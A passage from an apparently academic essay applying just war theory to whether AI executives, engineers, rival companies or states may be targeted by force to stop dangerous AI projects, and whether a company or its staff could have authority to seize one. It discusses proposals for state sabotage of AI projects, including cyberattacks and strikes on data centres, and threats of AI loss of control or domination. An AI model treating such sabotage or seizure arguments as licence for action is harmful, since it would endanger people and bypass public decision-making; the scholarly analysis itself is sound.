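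An offence already committed can supply what is missing in the boy's case. McMahan describes a violent man who holds his wife captive for the two days before he leaves for a year of military service. Two days of captivity would not justify killing him, but the captivity also makes him better able to kill her, and the two threats together may justify killing him. Lying on his tax return would not make him liable to preventive force, because it has nothing to do with the danger. An AI developer's work does contribute to the danger, but it is harder to show that the work is already wrongful when it breaks no law or agreement.

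In the earlier *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), however, McMahan argues that people can be liable without being at fault. In one example, a careful driver loses control of a well-maintained car through bad luck and will kill a pedestrian unless she blows up the car first. The driver is liable because he chose to set a heavy machine in motion, knowing that it carried a small risk to others. In another, a criminal has secretly connected a man's mobile phone to a bomb, and the man is about to make a call. He is not liable, because he could not have foreseen any danger.

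AI developers resemble the driver in that they foresee the danger, and some of them describe it in public. Scher and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. But the driver's car is already heading for somebody. A seizure before a dangerous system exists looks more like blowing up a parked car, which the risk of driving does not justify.

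The size of the risk weakens this comparison. If a man knew that his brakes failed on one journey in ten, a neighbour could reasonably take his keys before he set off, but she could not shoot him. According to McMahan, how much defensive harm is proportionate depends on the severity and probability of the threatened harm, and apparently also on the culpability of the person who threatens it. A staff seizure might do little more to the executives than take away their control of a system, which is closer to taking the keys than to shooting the driver.

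McMahan's 2005 theory also requires a real threat. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, there is a 90 per cent chance that the system would not have caused one, in which case the executives would resemble a man aiming a gun that he wrongly believes to be loaded. McMahan suggests that killing such a man may be excusable but unjustified, even though the man, unlike the executives, is trying to commit murder. In his work on preventive war, McMahan accepts that a person can already be responsible for increasing a risk, but his example is again an enemy who has decided to kill. Neither paper settles how to treat people who create a large risk of an accident. Holding them liable for the risk itself seems plausible where the coercion is mild, since a reckless gamble with other people's lives wrongs them even if it turns out well, but the risk alone is a much weaker ground for injuring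 anybody.

People who seize an AI system also impose a risk. If the system would have been safe with its owners but becomes dangerous once seized, the people who seized it are the ones liable to defensive force.

### From executives to the public

The case for liability to defensive harm is strongest for executives, because they know about the risk and decide to run it. The fact that engineers do the work does not weaken this case. McMahan argues that an official who invents a legal excuse for torture can be liable to defensive harm, even though someone else carries out the torture.

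Many executives would reply that the race will continue without them and that it is better for careful people to lead it. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has indicated that he takes part because he believes others would build superintelligence anyway. In McMahan's theory, good reasons do not remove liability. An ambulance driver who loses control on the way to an accident is as liable as someone driving to the shops, because there is no principled way to separate reasons that would excuse a driver from reasons that would not.

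The executives' reply would succeed if taking part made the world safer by enough to justify the risk. Their conduct would then be objectively justified, and McMahan holds that justification defeats liability. His example is a pilot in a just war whose bombing of a military target will unavoidably kill some civilians. The pilot is not liable, yet the civilians may shoot him down to save themselves, and he may defend himself against them. Neutral third parties must not intervene. If an AI threatened everybody, there would be no neutral third parties, so each side could claim a right to fight the other.

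Engineers resemble soldiers whose country has not yet gone to war. McMahan denies that soldiers are liable merely because they would obey an unjust order, since experiments suggest that most people would obey one too. Volunteers may share some responsibility once their government starts planning an unjust war, because they committed themselves to take part when they enlisted. Conscripts who know nothing of the plan have very little responsibility, and soldiers who will leave the army before the attack seem to have none. Engineers are volunteers, and many could find other work. Those who train the most capable system know more about the danger than most soldiers know about their government's plans. Someone who runs the payroll contributes almost nothing to that danger. Even slight liability might justify locking an engineer out of her work, but not endangering her life.

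A rival firm's liability depends on its own project. A firm close to building a dangerous system may be as liable as anyone. One that is years behind is more like the boy with the dangerous genes, because it has so far created little risk, even if it would create a great deal later. A leading company's accusations against its rivals would usually apply to itself as well. McMahan makes a similar point about the American case against Iraq in 2003, which cited weapons of mass destruction, a history of aggression and threatening language. He argues that all three were also true of the United States.

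Governments that run AI projects bear the same kind of responsibility as other developers. A government that only permits private projects contributes less. Officials who knowingly remove a safeguard for a developer's benefit are closer to McMahan's official than legislators who fail to pass a law. Most members of the public are not liable. A customer who pays for a chatbot has no good reason to think that the payment endangers anyone, and it contributes very little to the danger. A state takeover would therefore coerce mostly people who have done nothing to lose their rights, and its supporters would have to defend it as the lesser evil.

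### Mixed motives

People who seized an AI system might sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe and also own shares in the company, resent a competitor or enjoy power. Mixed motives do not by themselves defeat a just cause. A lifeguard who hopes for a reward is still justified in rescuing a swimmer. The group's aims matter more than its motives. If it wants both to end the danger and to remain in charge, the danger can justify only what is necessary to end it.

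Motives also matter indirectly, because they can distort the estimate of danger on which the cause depends. Someone who has spent years competing with another laboratory may find it easy to believe that its staff are reckless. McMahan notes that citizens of most countries think the threats they face must be unjust and the threats they pose must be just, so he expects states to misapply even a sound doctrine of preventive war. There is no obvious reason why companies would avoid the same mistake.

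A staff seizure would probably ruin the company, so insiders who own shares would usually lose money by it, unless they expected to keep the system for their own profit. Shutting down a rival, by contrast, could make shareholders richer. A wish for power is the hardest of the three motives to rule out, because every seizure gives power to the people who carry it out.

McMahan says that an "intentionometer" that infallibly detected people's intentions would change the whole morality of preventive force. Without one, the group has to guess at the executives' intentions, and the public has to guess at the group's. Outsiders can learn something from commitments that an insincere group would be reluctant to make. A company could halt its own project first, and insiders could give away their shares, much as Buchanan and Keohane propose that states put assets in escrow. These steps wouldn't prove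 sincerity, since someone who cared more about power than money would gladly give up the shares.

### Proposals for states to use force

Two proposals from 2025 would let states act against dangerous AI projects. One, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would create a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and place those above 10²² under supervision. Inspectors would monitor any concentration of AI chips equivalent to about 16 or more Nvidia H100s, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

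If a state or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, coalition members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then escalate to other means of disrupting the project, which the draft covers in an article on protective actions. Scher and colleagues compare such measures with earlier interventions against states that broke arms-control agreements.

The treaty rests on a broad view of just cause. The developer need not intend harm, the danger need not be imminent, and a 10 per cent chance of extinction is enough. The treaty's limit on training operations is also low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as the limit allows. The coalition could therefore stop a project whose current system was harmless, because breaking the limit would be a step towards a harmful one.

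For the parties to the treaty, the limit supplies much of what Walzer and McMahan find missing. A party that exceeded it would break an agreed limit in an arms race, which Walzer allows may count as a threat. It would also commit an offence that increases the risk, as Iraq would have done if it had really kept forbidden weapons in 2003. This reasoning does not cover states that never signed, so the coalition would have to rely on the danger itself to justify acting against them, as a company would.

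In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a system of deterrence without a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, by methods that could range from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. The threat of sabotage is meant to discourage states from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this partly a description of how the great powers already stand towards one another, and not only a claim about what those powers may permissibly do.

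Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons for sabotage. A state might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or it might keep control and use the AI to dominate everyone else. The treaty mainly addresses loss of control. The fear of domination is closer to an older argument for preventive war, which holds that a state may attack a neighbour because its power is growing. Walzer rejects that argument and requires that the neighbour actually be preparing for war. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that superintelligence would threaten other states' survival, not just their rank. Even so, a state that built it purely for defence could give its rivals the same reason to attack.

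The proposals also differ on who may decide. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and other states could join. Under mutual sabotage, each rival state judges for itself when a project has become too dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues do recommend some safeguards, including clear escalation ladders, transparency about data centres and building them far from cities.

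Neither proposal lets companies use force. Under mutual sabotage, if a company shut down a rival, foreign governments could see this as a bid for dominance by the company's home state and attack the company's data centres. Under the treaty, the coalition would have a reason to shut the company down if the company's own system had exceeded the limit.

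## Right authority: whether anyone but a state can have it

The draft treaty and the system of mutual sabotage both leave the use of force to governments. Just war theorists mostly did the same for centuries, through the condition of right authority. Parry (2015), in *Just War Theory, Legitimate Authority, and Irregular Belligerency*, follows the philosopher Christopher Toner in saying that this condition concerns who is waging a war, while the others concern what the war does, why and how. A government with a wicked cause can therefore meet this condition while a group with an excellent cause and a sound plan fails it.

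### What the condition is for

The oldest purpose of the right authority requirement is to stop private wars, which troubled medieval church lawyers. The philosopher David Luban has a similar worry about armed bands that set out to save strangers. Benbaji (2015), in *Legitimate Authority in War*, quotes his warning that "self-appointed saviours" become hard to distinguish from mafias. Both carry weapons and claim to protect people without answering to anyone.

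The condition also gives each side a single decision-maker. Buchanan explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that one authority can keep its fighters disciplined, make them obey the rules of war, and negotiate a peace. If three militias all claim to fight for the same people, a ceasefire with one of them leaves the other two free to keep fighting.

Finally, the condition protects the taxpayers who fund a war, the soldiers who could die in it, and the civilians who live where the enemy would retaliate. Parry suggests that if the decision has to go through official procedures, leaders are less likely to act rashly, private interests find it harder to gain control, and the outcome is more likely to match what citizens want.

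These are reasons to keep the decision away from unaccountable people, and they do not all favour states. A dictator who starts a war on a whim may provide a single command, but he does nothing for the people who suffer in it. A well-organised liberation movement that consults its people may serve all these purposes.

### From sovereigns to liberation movements

Aquinas reserved the decision for the sovereign and, as Buchanan reads him, also condemned rebellion and urged obedience to whoever rules. Suárez, who was slightly more permissive, thought that "lesser magistrates", officials who rank below the ruler, could try to overthrow a government, but that people without an office could not. A provincial governor could therefore lead a revolt that a merchant could not, even if both had the same grievance and chance of success. This rule keeps the decision with people who already have some public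 responsibility, but it gives no say to those who will suffer from the revolt.

The early theorists were less strict about defence. Vitoria held that only a commonwealth may punish by war, but Benbaji quotes him as saying that "any person, even a private citizen, may declare and wage a defensive war". Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, held that only the sovereign may wage wars that endanger the state itself, but he also allowed private wars.

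Some philosophers have gone further and argued that nobody could ever have the authority to overthrow a government. Christine Korsgaard and Katrin Flikschuh find this argument in Kant:

1. Overthrowing a government is right only if it expresses the general will, the will of the people as one body. Otherwise some people are imposing their private will on the rest.
2. Only the existing supreme authority can express the general will or act for it.
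3. Therefore nobody can rightly overthrow that authority.

The argument does not depend on a prediction of chaos, so a promising plan for keeping order does not rebut it. Buchanan replies that a sufficiently destructive tyranny may be worse than the private will of those who remove it. He would allow them to act if they aim at justice for everyone, use the least coercion that will achieve it and are likely to succeed. He accepts that they lack authority but denies that they always need it.

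John Locke had moved authority from rulers to the people a century before Kant. He treated a government as a trustee, which the people may dismiss if it violates the rights it exists to protect. He largely avoided the question of who may act when the people cannot meet to decide, by assuming that nobody would revolt until the people as a whole had suffered badly.

The usual modern reading of right authority admits some non-state groups. Benbaji traces this to the legal order after the Second World War, which treats national defence as a just cause and the right of stateless peoples to fight for independence as its counterpart. On this reading, the African National Congress could meet the condition because it represented a political community, while al-Qaida could not. The state is still the model, since such a movement qualifies by seeking a state for its people. Eckert, a political scientist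 who wants to admit some non-state groups, objects to defining authority as state authority because that would make every use of force by anyone else unethical by definition.

### Two claims under one name

*Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War* (Parry 2017) distinguishes two moral claims that philosophers call "legitimate authority". One can accept either without the other.

The *restrictive* claim, which is the one in the textbooks, holds that a war is permissible only if an agent with certain properties wages it. Without such an agent, even a war with a just cause and a proportionate plan is wrong. Theorists who accept this claim may still disagree about whether the necessary property is statehood, popular support or something else.

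The *permissive* claim is that people who fight for an agent with authority may do things that would otherwise be wrong. Walzer, for example, holds that soldiers may attack enemy soldiers even if their own country started the war unjustly, whereas nobody thinks a bank robber may shoot guards, even if he shoots no one else.

Parry argues that the usual explanations of this difference fail. If posing a threat were enough to make someone a fair target, a murderer could rightly kill a victim who fought back. The fact that soldiers volunteer doesn't explain the difference either. A bodyguard who agrees to protect a witness from the Mafia accepts a risk, but an assassin who shoots the bodyguard still wrongs her. Another possible explanation is the authority of whoever sends the soldiers.

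The restrictive claim is the more serious obstacle for a non-state group, because if it is true, the group could be wrong to fight at all. If only the permissive claim is true, a group without authority may still fight, but its members have to justify each harm as any private person would.

### The reductivist challenge

Reductivists reject both claims. Their argument against the restrictive one has three premises:

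1. Any individual may use necessary and proportionate force to defend others against a wrongful attack, and may sometimes harm bystanders to prevent a much greater evil. Nobody has to authorise this.
2. A war consists of many such acts, and the same moral principles govern them all.
3. If every act of force in a war is permissible on these grounds, so is the war.

A war can therefore be permissible even if nobody has authorised the people who wage it. On Fabre's view, this holds even for disorganised groups. Parry points out that a reductivist can still agree that a group's size or structure affects its chance of success, and deny only that these properties are a separate condition for a permissible war.

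Reductivists reject the permissive claim. They argue that liability and the lesser evil are the only grounds for killing people without their consent, and that a government cannot add to those grounds by issuing an order. McMahan has called this the "No Extensions Principle". It implies that a state's soldiers have no more right to kill than rebels with the same cause.

Two examples illustrate the challenge to the requirement of right authority. Fabre asks whether America's part in the Second World War would have been unjust if President Roosevelt had fought without the approval of Congress or the public. She thinks not, and infers that an individual does not need the consent of the people she fights for either. In an example that Benbaji discusses, a general realises that a neighbouring country is about to attack, but his political leaders do not see the danger because of a common misconception.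 Thousands of innocent people on both sides would die if he waited for their order, so he attacks first and hides what he has done.

It is hard to believe that the general should have let thousands of people die, so the example shows that an unauthorised war could be for the best. It is much less useful to someone who has to decide whether to trust his own judgement. In the example, the general is right about the danger by stipulation. A real general cannot take that for granted, and officers who start wars on their own initiative usually believe that they have seen something their leaders missed.

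### Whether victims can refuse to be defended

One way to defend the authority condition is to deny the first premise. Parry imagines that Angela wrongly attacks Vicky, who is fully competent and refuses Rachel's help. It seems wrong for Rachel to use force anyway, although Angela could not complain. If so, even individual defence includes a small version of this condition, because the defender needs the victim's consent or at least must not override her refusal.

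Finlay takes a similar view. He makes exceptions for parents who protect their children and for people who rescue a victim who is unable to decide. But when victims can decide and express their wishes, he thinks a defender who ignores those wishes may wrong them, even if she does not wrong the attacker.

Steinhoff (2014), in *Finlay on Legitimate Authority*, argues that it can be justified to defend people who have asked not to be defended. In his example, a group of Swedish pacifists have publicly waived their right to life and asked everyone not to defend them. Militarists arrive and start shooting them, and the police stop the gunmen by force. Steinhoff finds it absurd to call the police unjustified, because they interfered only with the attackers. If victims had a right not to be defended, they could presumably enforce it by tasering their rescuers, which he finds just as absurd.

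Steinhoff seems right about rescues that endanger only the attackers. But a war often endangers the very people it should save, because they live where the armies fight.

Parry sees a further difficulty when there are many victims instead of one. Suppose kidnappers are torturing ten members of a religious group, and a sniper could free them all. Eight refuse rescue because they are committed to nonviolence, but two want it. Parry thinks the sniper may shoot, since the eight can refuse for themselves but not for the other two. If the same were true of wars, one willing victim would be enough to meet the consent requirement, which would then restrict almost nobody.

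He gives three reasons why wars may require wider agreement. Wars often defend goods that a people holds in common, such as territory or self-government, and a vote seems a suitable way to decide about those. Wars also endanger the people they are supposed to help. And a defender who harms bystanders has to justify the harm by the benefit to the victims, which is harder if most of the victims reject the benefit.

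It is also unclear who should have a vote. In another of Parry's examples, the Welsh begin to oppress the Scots violently, and France considers intervening. The Welsh wrongdoers should not be able to veto an intervention that would stop them. If the English, who are bystanders, had a vote, they could outvote all the Scots and block the intervention. Yet ignoring bystanders also seems wrong, because a war may harm them or send refugees across their borders. French taxpayers would have a claim too, unless they already had a duty to help. Parry leaves open how to weigh these groups against one another, and it becomes harder to say whose agreement would be enough as someone claims to defend more people.

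### Benbaji's vetoes

Benbaji treats authority mainly as a power to stop a war. He gives a veto to each of three groups, which often overlap:

- the *political society*, in whose name the fighters act or ought to act
- the *beneficiaries*, whom the fighters claim to be helping
- the *bearers*, who supply the resources and run the risks on the fighters' own side

In a war of national defence, the people who fight, the people in whose name they fight, and the people who benefit are usually all citizens of one country. In a humanitarian intervention, the people who benefit are foreigners. When American forces intervened in Kosovo, they acted in the name of Americans for the benefit of people in Kosovo.

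The argument for giving vetoes to beneficiaries and bearers comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. He holds that one person has authority over another if the second would better meet the standards that already apply to him by following the first person's directives than by relying on his own judgement. Suppose two siblings quarrel over their mother's estate and, because each is biased, hire an arbitrator. His ruling replaces their own reasoning rather than adding another opinion for them to weigh, because they would have no reason to hire him if they were going to reopen the question whenever they disagreed with him.

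Benbaji applies this to leaders who are considering a war, on three factual assumptions. Leaders have a distorted incentive to fight, because victory can bring them fame and power at little personal risk. The supposed beneficiaries know better than the leaders how much they value the promised good. And people who would bear a war's burdens have a strong reason to prefer any acceptable peaceful alternative. If the beneficiaries or those who would bear the burdens refuse, their refusal is therefore evidence that the war lacks a just cause, or is unnecessary or disproportionate. Leaders who respect such vetoes will start fewer unjust wars than leaders who trust themselves, so they should treat a veto as decisive, not just as one consideration against the war.

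The political society needs a different argument, since its members may gain nothing from the war, risk nothing and have no special knowledge of its merits. Benbaji thinks they are entitled to a fair procedure. He imagines two parties, Greens and Capitalists, who disagree about how to use resources that will vanish unless they settle the dispute. By each party's own values, winning is worth 10, losing costs 2 and doing nothing is worth 0. If each party has an even chance of winning, the expected value of a fair vote to each is

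0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4

Both parties therefore have reason to agree to the vote in advance. But their agreement would be pointless if the loser could ignore the result whenever he still believed he was right. The general who attacked first broke such an agreement, because in his society the chain of command settles disputes between officers and politicians about when to fight. His war may still have been just. On Benbaji's view, a veto can make it wrong for a particular person to fight a just war without making the war itself unjust.

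Nobody has to respect a veto that is obviously mistaken, if they can see the mistake without going through the whole argument again. A veto also has no authority if the people who issue it are radically uninformed. And some private wars need no authorisation. Benbaji imagines a few citizens who use force to keep an oppressive regime out of the small area where they live. They fight for themselves, at their own risk and in nobody else's name, so they have no larger group to ask.

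Benbaji acknowledges that determined politicians could use these limits as excuses. He replies that he is describing a moral constraint, which the laws of war can turn into rules that are easier to enforce. The exception for clear mistakes is also narrow. If experts disagree about a danger and only a long argument could establish it, the public's refusal to act is not a clear mistake in Raz's sense, even if it turns out to be a terrible one.

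A more serious weakness of the bearers' veto, which Benbaji partly concedes, is that leaders can satisfy the bearers by shifting the risk to other people. He suggests that President Clinton may have implicitly relied on the bearers' authority when he ruled out ground troops in Kosovo and used only air power. Outsiders put at risk have no veto as bearers, so the proportionality condition has to protect them.

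Parry uses Raz's theory to defend a limited version of the permissive claim. If a commander is better than the soldiers at judging when it is right to cause harm, the soldiers will do less wrong overall by obeying. They could then have a duty to carry out some mistaken orders, unless the mistake is clear or they have good evidence that the commander is incompetent or lying. Parry thinks many states fail this test for much of what they do in war. A non-state command could pass it in principle, but only if its judgement about causing harm was better than its members'.

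### Finlay, Steinhoff and Litwin on non-state groups

Finlay holds non-state groups to a higher standard than states. In *Legitimacy and Non-State Political Violence* (2010), the article that Steinhoff criticises, he credits states with "Lesser Moral Authority". By convention, when a state starts a war, even an unjust one, the laws of war take effect and its soldiers may attack enemy soldiers without being criminals. The convention is useful because it encourages soldiers to spare civilians.

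A non-state group does not have the authority to wage war by default. It must first satisfy the conditions for a just war, which Finlay thinks typically include consulting the people it claims to represent and winning their support. Without these conditions, he argues, any gang with a political slogan could declare war, kill soldiers, make peace and demand the release of its captured members. If a group fails to meet them, he would in some cases call even its attacks on soldiers terrorist.

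Steinhoff replies that states can do the same. A government that wants its neighbour's oil can declare war, kill soldiers and get its captured soldiers back when the fighting ends. He also denies that a convention about punishment can change what is morally permissible. Suppose a ruler found he could reduce ethnic violence overall by licensing everyone to kill members of one minority. A licensed killer would wrong his victims as much as an unlicensed one. If a group has full authority whenever it satisfies the other conditions, the term adds nothing to them.

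Steinhoff is right to distinguish impunity from permissibility, but Finlay has a better case on the practical point. A decent state has police and courts that can deal with private violence, but no comparable institution has authority over states. A legal privilege that limits the damage between states could therefore do harm within a state.

The charge that authority is redundant is also hasty, because consultation matters in its own right. Nobody can be sure whether force will succeed or whether a peaceful solution will appear later. Finlay argues that the people who will live with the result should help decide how much risk to accept and how long to wait. A group that does not consult them takes that decision away from them, even if its calculations are correct.

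Steinhoff adds that a non-state group need not claim to represent anybody and can fight for its own rights or to defend the moral order. That is a good answer for people who endanger only themselves and their attackers, but it works less well for a group like Hezbollah. Benbaji notes that Hezbollah does not fight Israel in the name of the Lebanese people. Because Hezbollah uses Lebanon's territory and sovereignty, many people think it ought to fight in Lebanon's name or not at all.

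Litwin (2014), in *Who May Fight Just Wars?*, explains why a community has a claim on the people who fight from within it. He divides right authority into competence, standing and discipline. *Standing* is the right to make war on the community's behalf. Fighters need it because a threat from someone who represents a community exposes all its members to reprisals. *Discipline* requires fighters to ensure that neither they nor the people they enable bring harm to the community.

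Litwin's argument for standing rests on the controversial view that it is permissible to attack people who are not yet threats if features such as their community membership make them likely to become threats. But one can reject that view and keep the argument, since enemies often retaliate against whole communities whether or not they are entitled to. Standing and discipline are also matters of degree, and a group can gain or lose them during a conflict, so popular support on the first day would not authorise everything the group did later. Litwin's cases include the Moro insurgency in the Philippines and the *autodefensa* movement in Mexico.

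### Buchanan's four sources of authority

If revolutionaries need authority, they must get it from a source other than a state. Buchanan considers four possible sources and rejects them all, at least for revolutions against the worst regimes, where the cause is strongest.

One possible source of authority is the people's *consent*, given before the fighting starts. It will almost never be unanimous. If consent is required because nobody may arbitrarily put others at risk, the agreement of some people doesn't justify endangering those who refuse. Anyone who accepts less than unanimity has to specify how many people are enough. Valid consent is also nearly impossible to obtain under a tyranny, because the regime will not allow an honest vote, people are afraid to say what they think, and oppression may have distorted what they want.

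*Approval*, by which Buchanan means endorsement after the fact, raises the same problem of numbers and comes too late to guide anyone deciding whether to begin. A theorist might instead appeal to hypothetical consent, meaning what a rational person who valued freedom would agree to, but Buchanan doubts that this has the moral force of real consent. Before agreeing, the rational person would have to ask whether the war had a just cause, had a good chance of success and would do only proportionate harm, so the authority condition would add nothing to the others.

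*Representation* normally depends on elections or another public process, which an oppressive regime is unlikely to permit. Buchanan allows two exceptions. The revolutionaries may have won office before a coup removed them, or an earlier constitution may have authorised someone in advance to act. He compares this *pre-authorization* to an advance directive, in which a patient names someone to make medical decisions if she loses the capacity to do so. The French Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen recognised a right to resist tyranny. In Buchanan's account, a Turkish law on the armed forces went further by empowering the army to depose a government that violated the constitution's requirement of secular rule.

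Pre-authorization is the most promising of these ideas, because it lets people decide while they are still free who may act for them in an emergency. Buchanan complains that writers on revolutionary authority have overlooked it. The danger is that whoever holds this power may also decide whether the emergency has arrived. Leaving that judgement to someone else would be safer but slower.

The last candidate is *service to the common good*. The theologian Nigel Biggar has proposed that people can represent a nation if they are committed to its shared interests and act appropriately to promote them. Buchanan objects that nobody accepts this idea of authority anywhere else. Jones does not acquire the right to make decisions for Smith, let alone to endanger him, just because he cares about Smith's welfare and knows how to promote it. Several rival groups could also meet Biggar's conditions at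 once, which would defeat the purpose of having one decision-maker on each side.

Even a group with authority to start a revolution would not necessarily have authority for everything a revolution involves. Buchanan wants separate justifications for conscripting soldiers, taking property, punishing informers and suppressing rival leaders.

### When nobody can confer authority

Having found no source that works under a severe tyranny, Buchanan asks whether people always need authority to use force. He starts with violent anarchy, in which nobody is safe. He argues that a group could be justified in imposing order there without authority, and he describes a group that meets all of these conditions:

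- It is able to create basic order and lift everyone out of physical insecurity.
- It can do this only by imposing rules and backing them with force.
- No institution exists that could give it authority.
- No informal method could do so either, because oppression hides what people want or because their agreement would fall well short of unanimity.
- It is committed to providing security for everyone, by fair means and with the least coercion likely to work.
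- It is committed to helping build institutions that could make the continued use of coercion legitimate.
- It publicly commits itself to giving up power if those institutions confer legitimacy on someone else.

Buchanan thinks extreme tyrannies are enough like anarchy that the same reasoning covers people who can overthrow them and establish a minimally just order. On his view, authority is necessary wherever the conditions for conferring it exist, but people may sometimes act without it where those conditions are missing, at least if they act in a way that helps create them. He claims only that the argument is plausible enough to cast doubt on the traditional condition.

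The exception does not cover people who have lost a vote or expect to lose one, because they live under institutions that could authorise them, even if those institutions refuse. It is less clear whether the exception applies when a working legislature cannot act in the few days an emergency allows, or when a danger threatens many countries and no institution represents them all. A group that relied on the exception in either case would still have to promise to give up power.

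### Three non-state actors

The differences between these views are easiest to see in particular cases. Suppose that a liberation movement fights a brutal regime with the support of most of the people it oppresses. Suppose also that some foreign volunteers come upon a massacre and stop it by force without asking anyone. Finally, suppose that a small, secret group in a working democracy uses force to avert a danger that most citizens do not believe in, and puts those citizens at risk by doing so. If each group has a just cause and its force is necessary and proportionate, the positions suggest these verdicts:

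| Position | Liberation movement | Foreign volunteers | Secret group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suárez and Vitoria | Only if officials lead it | Permissible as private defence | Wrong |
| Fabre and Steinhoff | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Parry | Permissible if majority support is enough | Permissible if any victim wants rescue | Doubtful without the citizens' agreement |
| Benbaji | Permissible unless its people veto it | Permissible, as they act in nobody's name | Wrong unless the public is clearly mistaken or radically uninformed |
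| Finlay | Permissible | Permissible if the victims cannot decide | Wrong, with rare exceptions |
| Buchanan | May be permissible without authority | Permissible if nobody could authorise them | Wrong, as institutions could authorise it |

Every view in the table allows someone other than a state to use force in at least one of these cases. The volunteers are the easiest case to justify because they can stop when the killers stop, and they do not decide how the survivors will live.

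Philosophers disagree most about the secret group. Even Steinhoff requires the group to weigh the facts carefully, and one of those facts is that the citizens do not believe in the danger. If many informed people have considered the danger and do not believe in it, a responsible person has to ask why she is more likely to be right than they are. A reductivist could therefore hold that the group needs no authority and still advise it not to act.

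Fabre and Steinhoff disagree with Benbaji most sharply about a group that turns out to be right. On Fabre and Steinhoff's view, the group wronged nobody by acting without permission. On Benbaji's, it may have saved the citizens and still have wronged them, because it excluded them from a decision they were entitled to share.

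## Right authority: whether a company or its staff could have it

Unlike a secret group of citizens, an AI company has a lawful procedure for making decisions. Its owners appoint directors, the directors appoint a chief executive, and a charter sets out what the company is for. If the board votes to shut down a rival's dangerous project, the decision is at least official. But the board's authority comes from the owners and extends only as far as their own rights.

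### What a company can authorise

A board can switch off the company's system, sell it or dismiss the chief executive, but it cannot authorise anyone to damage a competitor's computers, because the owners never had that right and so could not pass it on. If a company's shareholders all voted to demolish the house next door, the neighbour would be wronged as much as if one shareholder had demolished it alone. A chief executive has even less authority, since his powers come from the board, which can withdraw them.

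A founding charter looks like a more promising source of authority, but it is not enough, even when people start an AI company to protect humanity. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, report testimony by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he and his cofounders started the company partly because they thought no one person should control artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans in every subject. A charter with that purpose can restrict what the company does, but founders cannot use it to give themselves rights over the people they promise to help, just as Jones does not acquire authority over Smith by caring about his welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this kind of authority would be open to all the usual objections to paternalism towards competent adults.

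Believing in a company's charter does not give someone the authority to enforce it, either. Musk, who cofounded OpenAI and later left, sued Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, for betraying its charitable mission. According to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed, so the court did not decide whether they had betrayed the mission. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware had already negotiated with OpenAI over its change to a for-profit structure, and the judge was reluctant to undo the work of public officials. Although Musk lost, he had a lawful way to pursue his complaint.

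A majority vote of the staff doesn't bind anyone outside the company, even though the majority can stop work and probably knows more about the system than the directors do. If nine in ten engineers voted to lock out the board, almost everyone the lockout endangered would have had no vote.

Public law sets the terms on which companies may endanger outsiders without their permission. A haulage firm can send out a lorry without asking each pedestrian, but it needs a licence, must obey speed limits and can be sued by people it injures. A company that seized control of AI would set those terms itself. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that even for ordinary uses of AI, corporate law lets firms deploy systems at scale without making clear who is responsible when the systems in effect make the decisions.

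### Authority in the three standard cases

*Public war and the requirement of legitimate authority* argues that private wars need no public authority, but that only legitimate states have the right to wage public wars, although extreme conditions can override that rule. On this account, a war is private if individuals defend their private rights, such as their lives, with their own means. It is public if it defends rights that a people holds in common, such as self-government, or if it relies on public means such as taxes and conscripts.

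A company that shuts down a rival's AI is deciding who may develop AI. That is a public question, even though the shutdown can look private because the company uses its own computers and money and claims to protect people's lives. A staff seizure is closer to private defence if the insiders only stop the system, though they use their employer's means to do so. A state takeover is public under any interpretation.

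Benbaji's vetoes count most heavily against a rival shutdown, because the supposed beneficiaries include almost everyone alive and the people who bear the risks include the company's fellow citizens. Like Hezbollah in Lebanon, the company relies on a country's territory and protection, so it ought to act in that country's name or not at all, even if it says that it acts in nobody's name.

AI researchers might instead claim authority in Raz's sense, as experts who understand the danger better than the public does. But a company that ruled on its competitors' projects would be a party to the dispute, like one of Raz's quarrelling siblings, and not the arbitrator they hired. Expertise also doesn't remove the need for consent, which a surgeon must get from her patient even though she knows more about the operation. And knowing how AI systems fail doesn't tell a researcher how much risk of war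 or loss of self-government other people would accept to prevent a failure.

Sreenivasan (2024), writing about when a minority may revolt, argues that the prospect of success is irrelevant to whether citizens have been released from their duty not to overthrow the government. On this view, an AI strong enough to guarantee a successful state takeover would remove one common objection to revolts, but it would not release the group using it from that duty. Suárez's rule would also exclude the company, because its directors get their posts from shareholders and are not magistrates of any kind.

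Reductivists such as Fabre and Steinhoff would ignore the board's vote. On their view, the company doesn't need authority, but following its official procedures is no defence either. An engineer who disabled a rival's system on the chief executive's orders would have to justify the harm as if it had been her own idea.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Authority inside a company can fail even when the rules are clear. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 without a full public explanation. His departure threw the company into disarray and set off an employee revolt, according to Good Morning America's *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI* (2024). He was reinstated within four days (Gerut, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, 2024).

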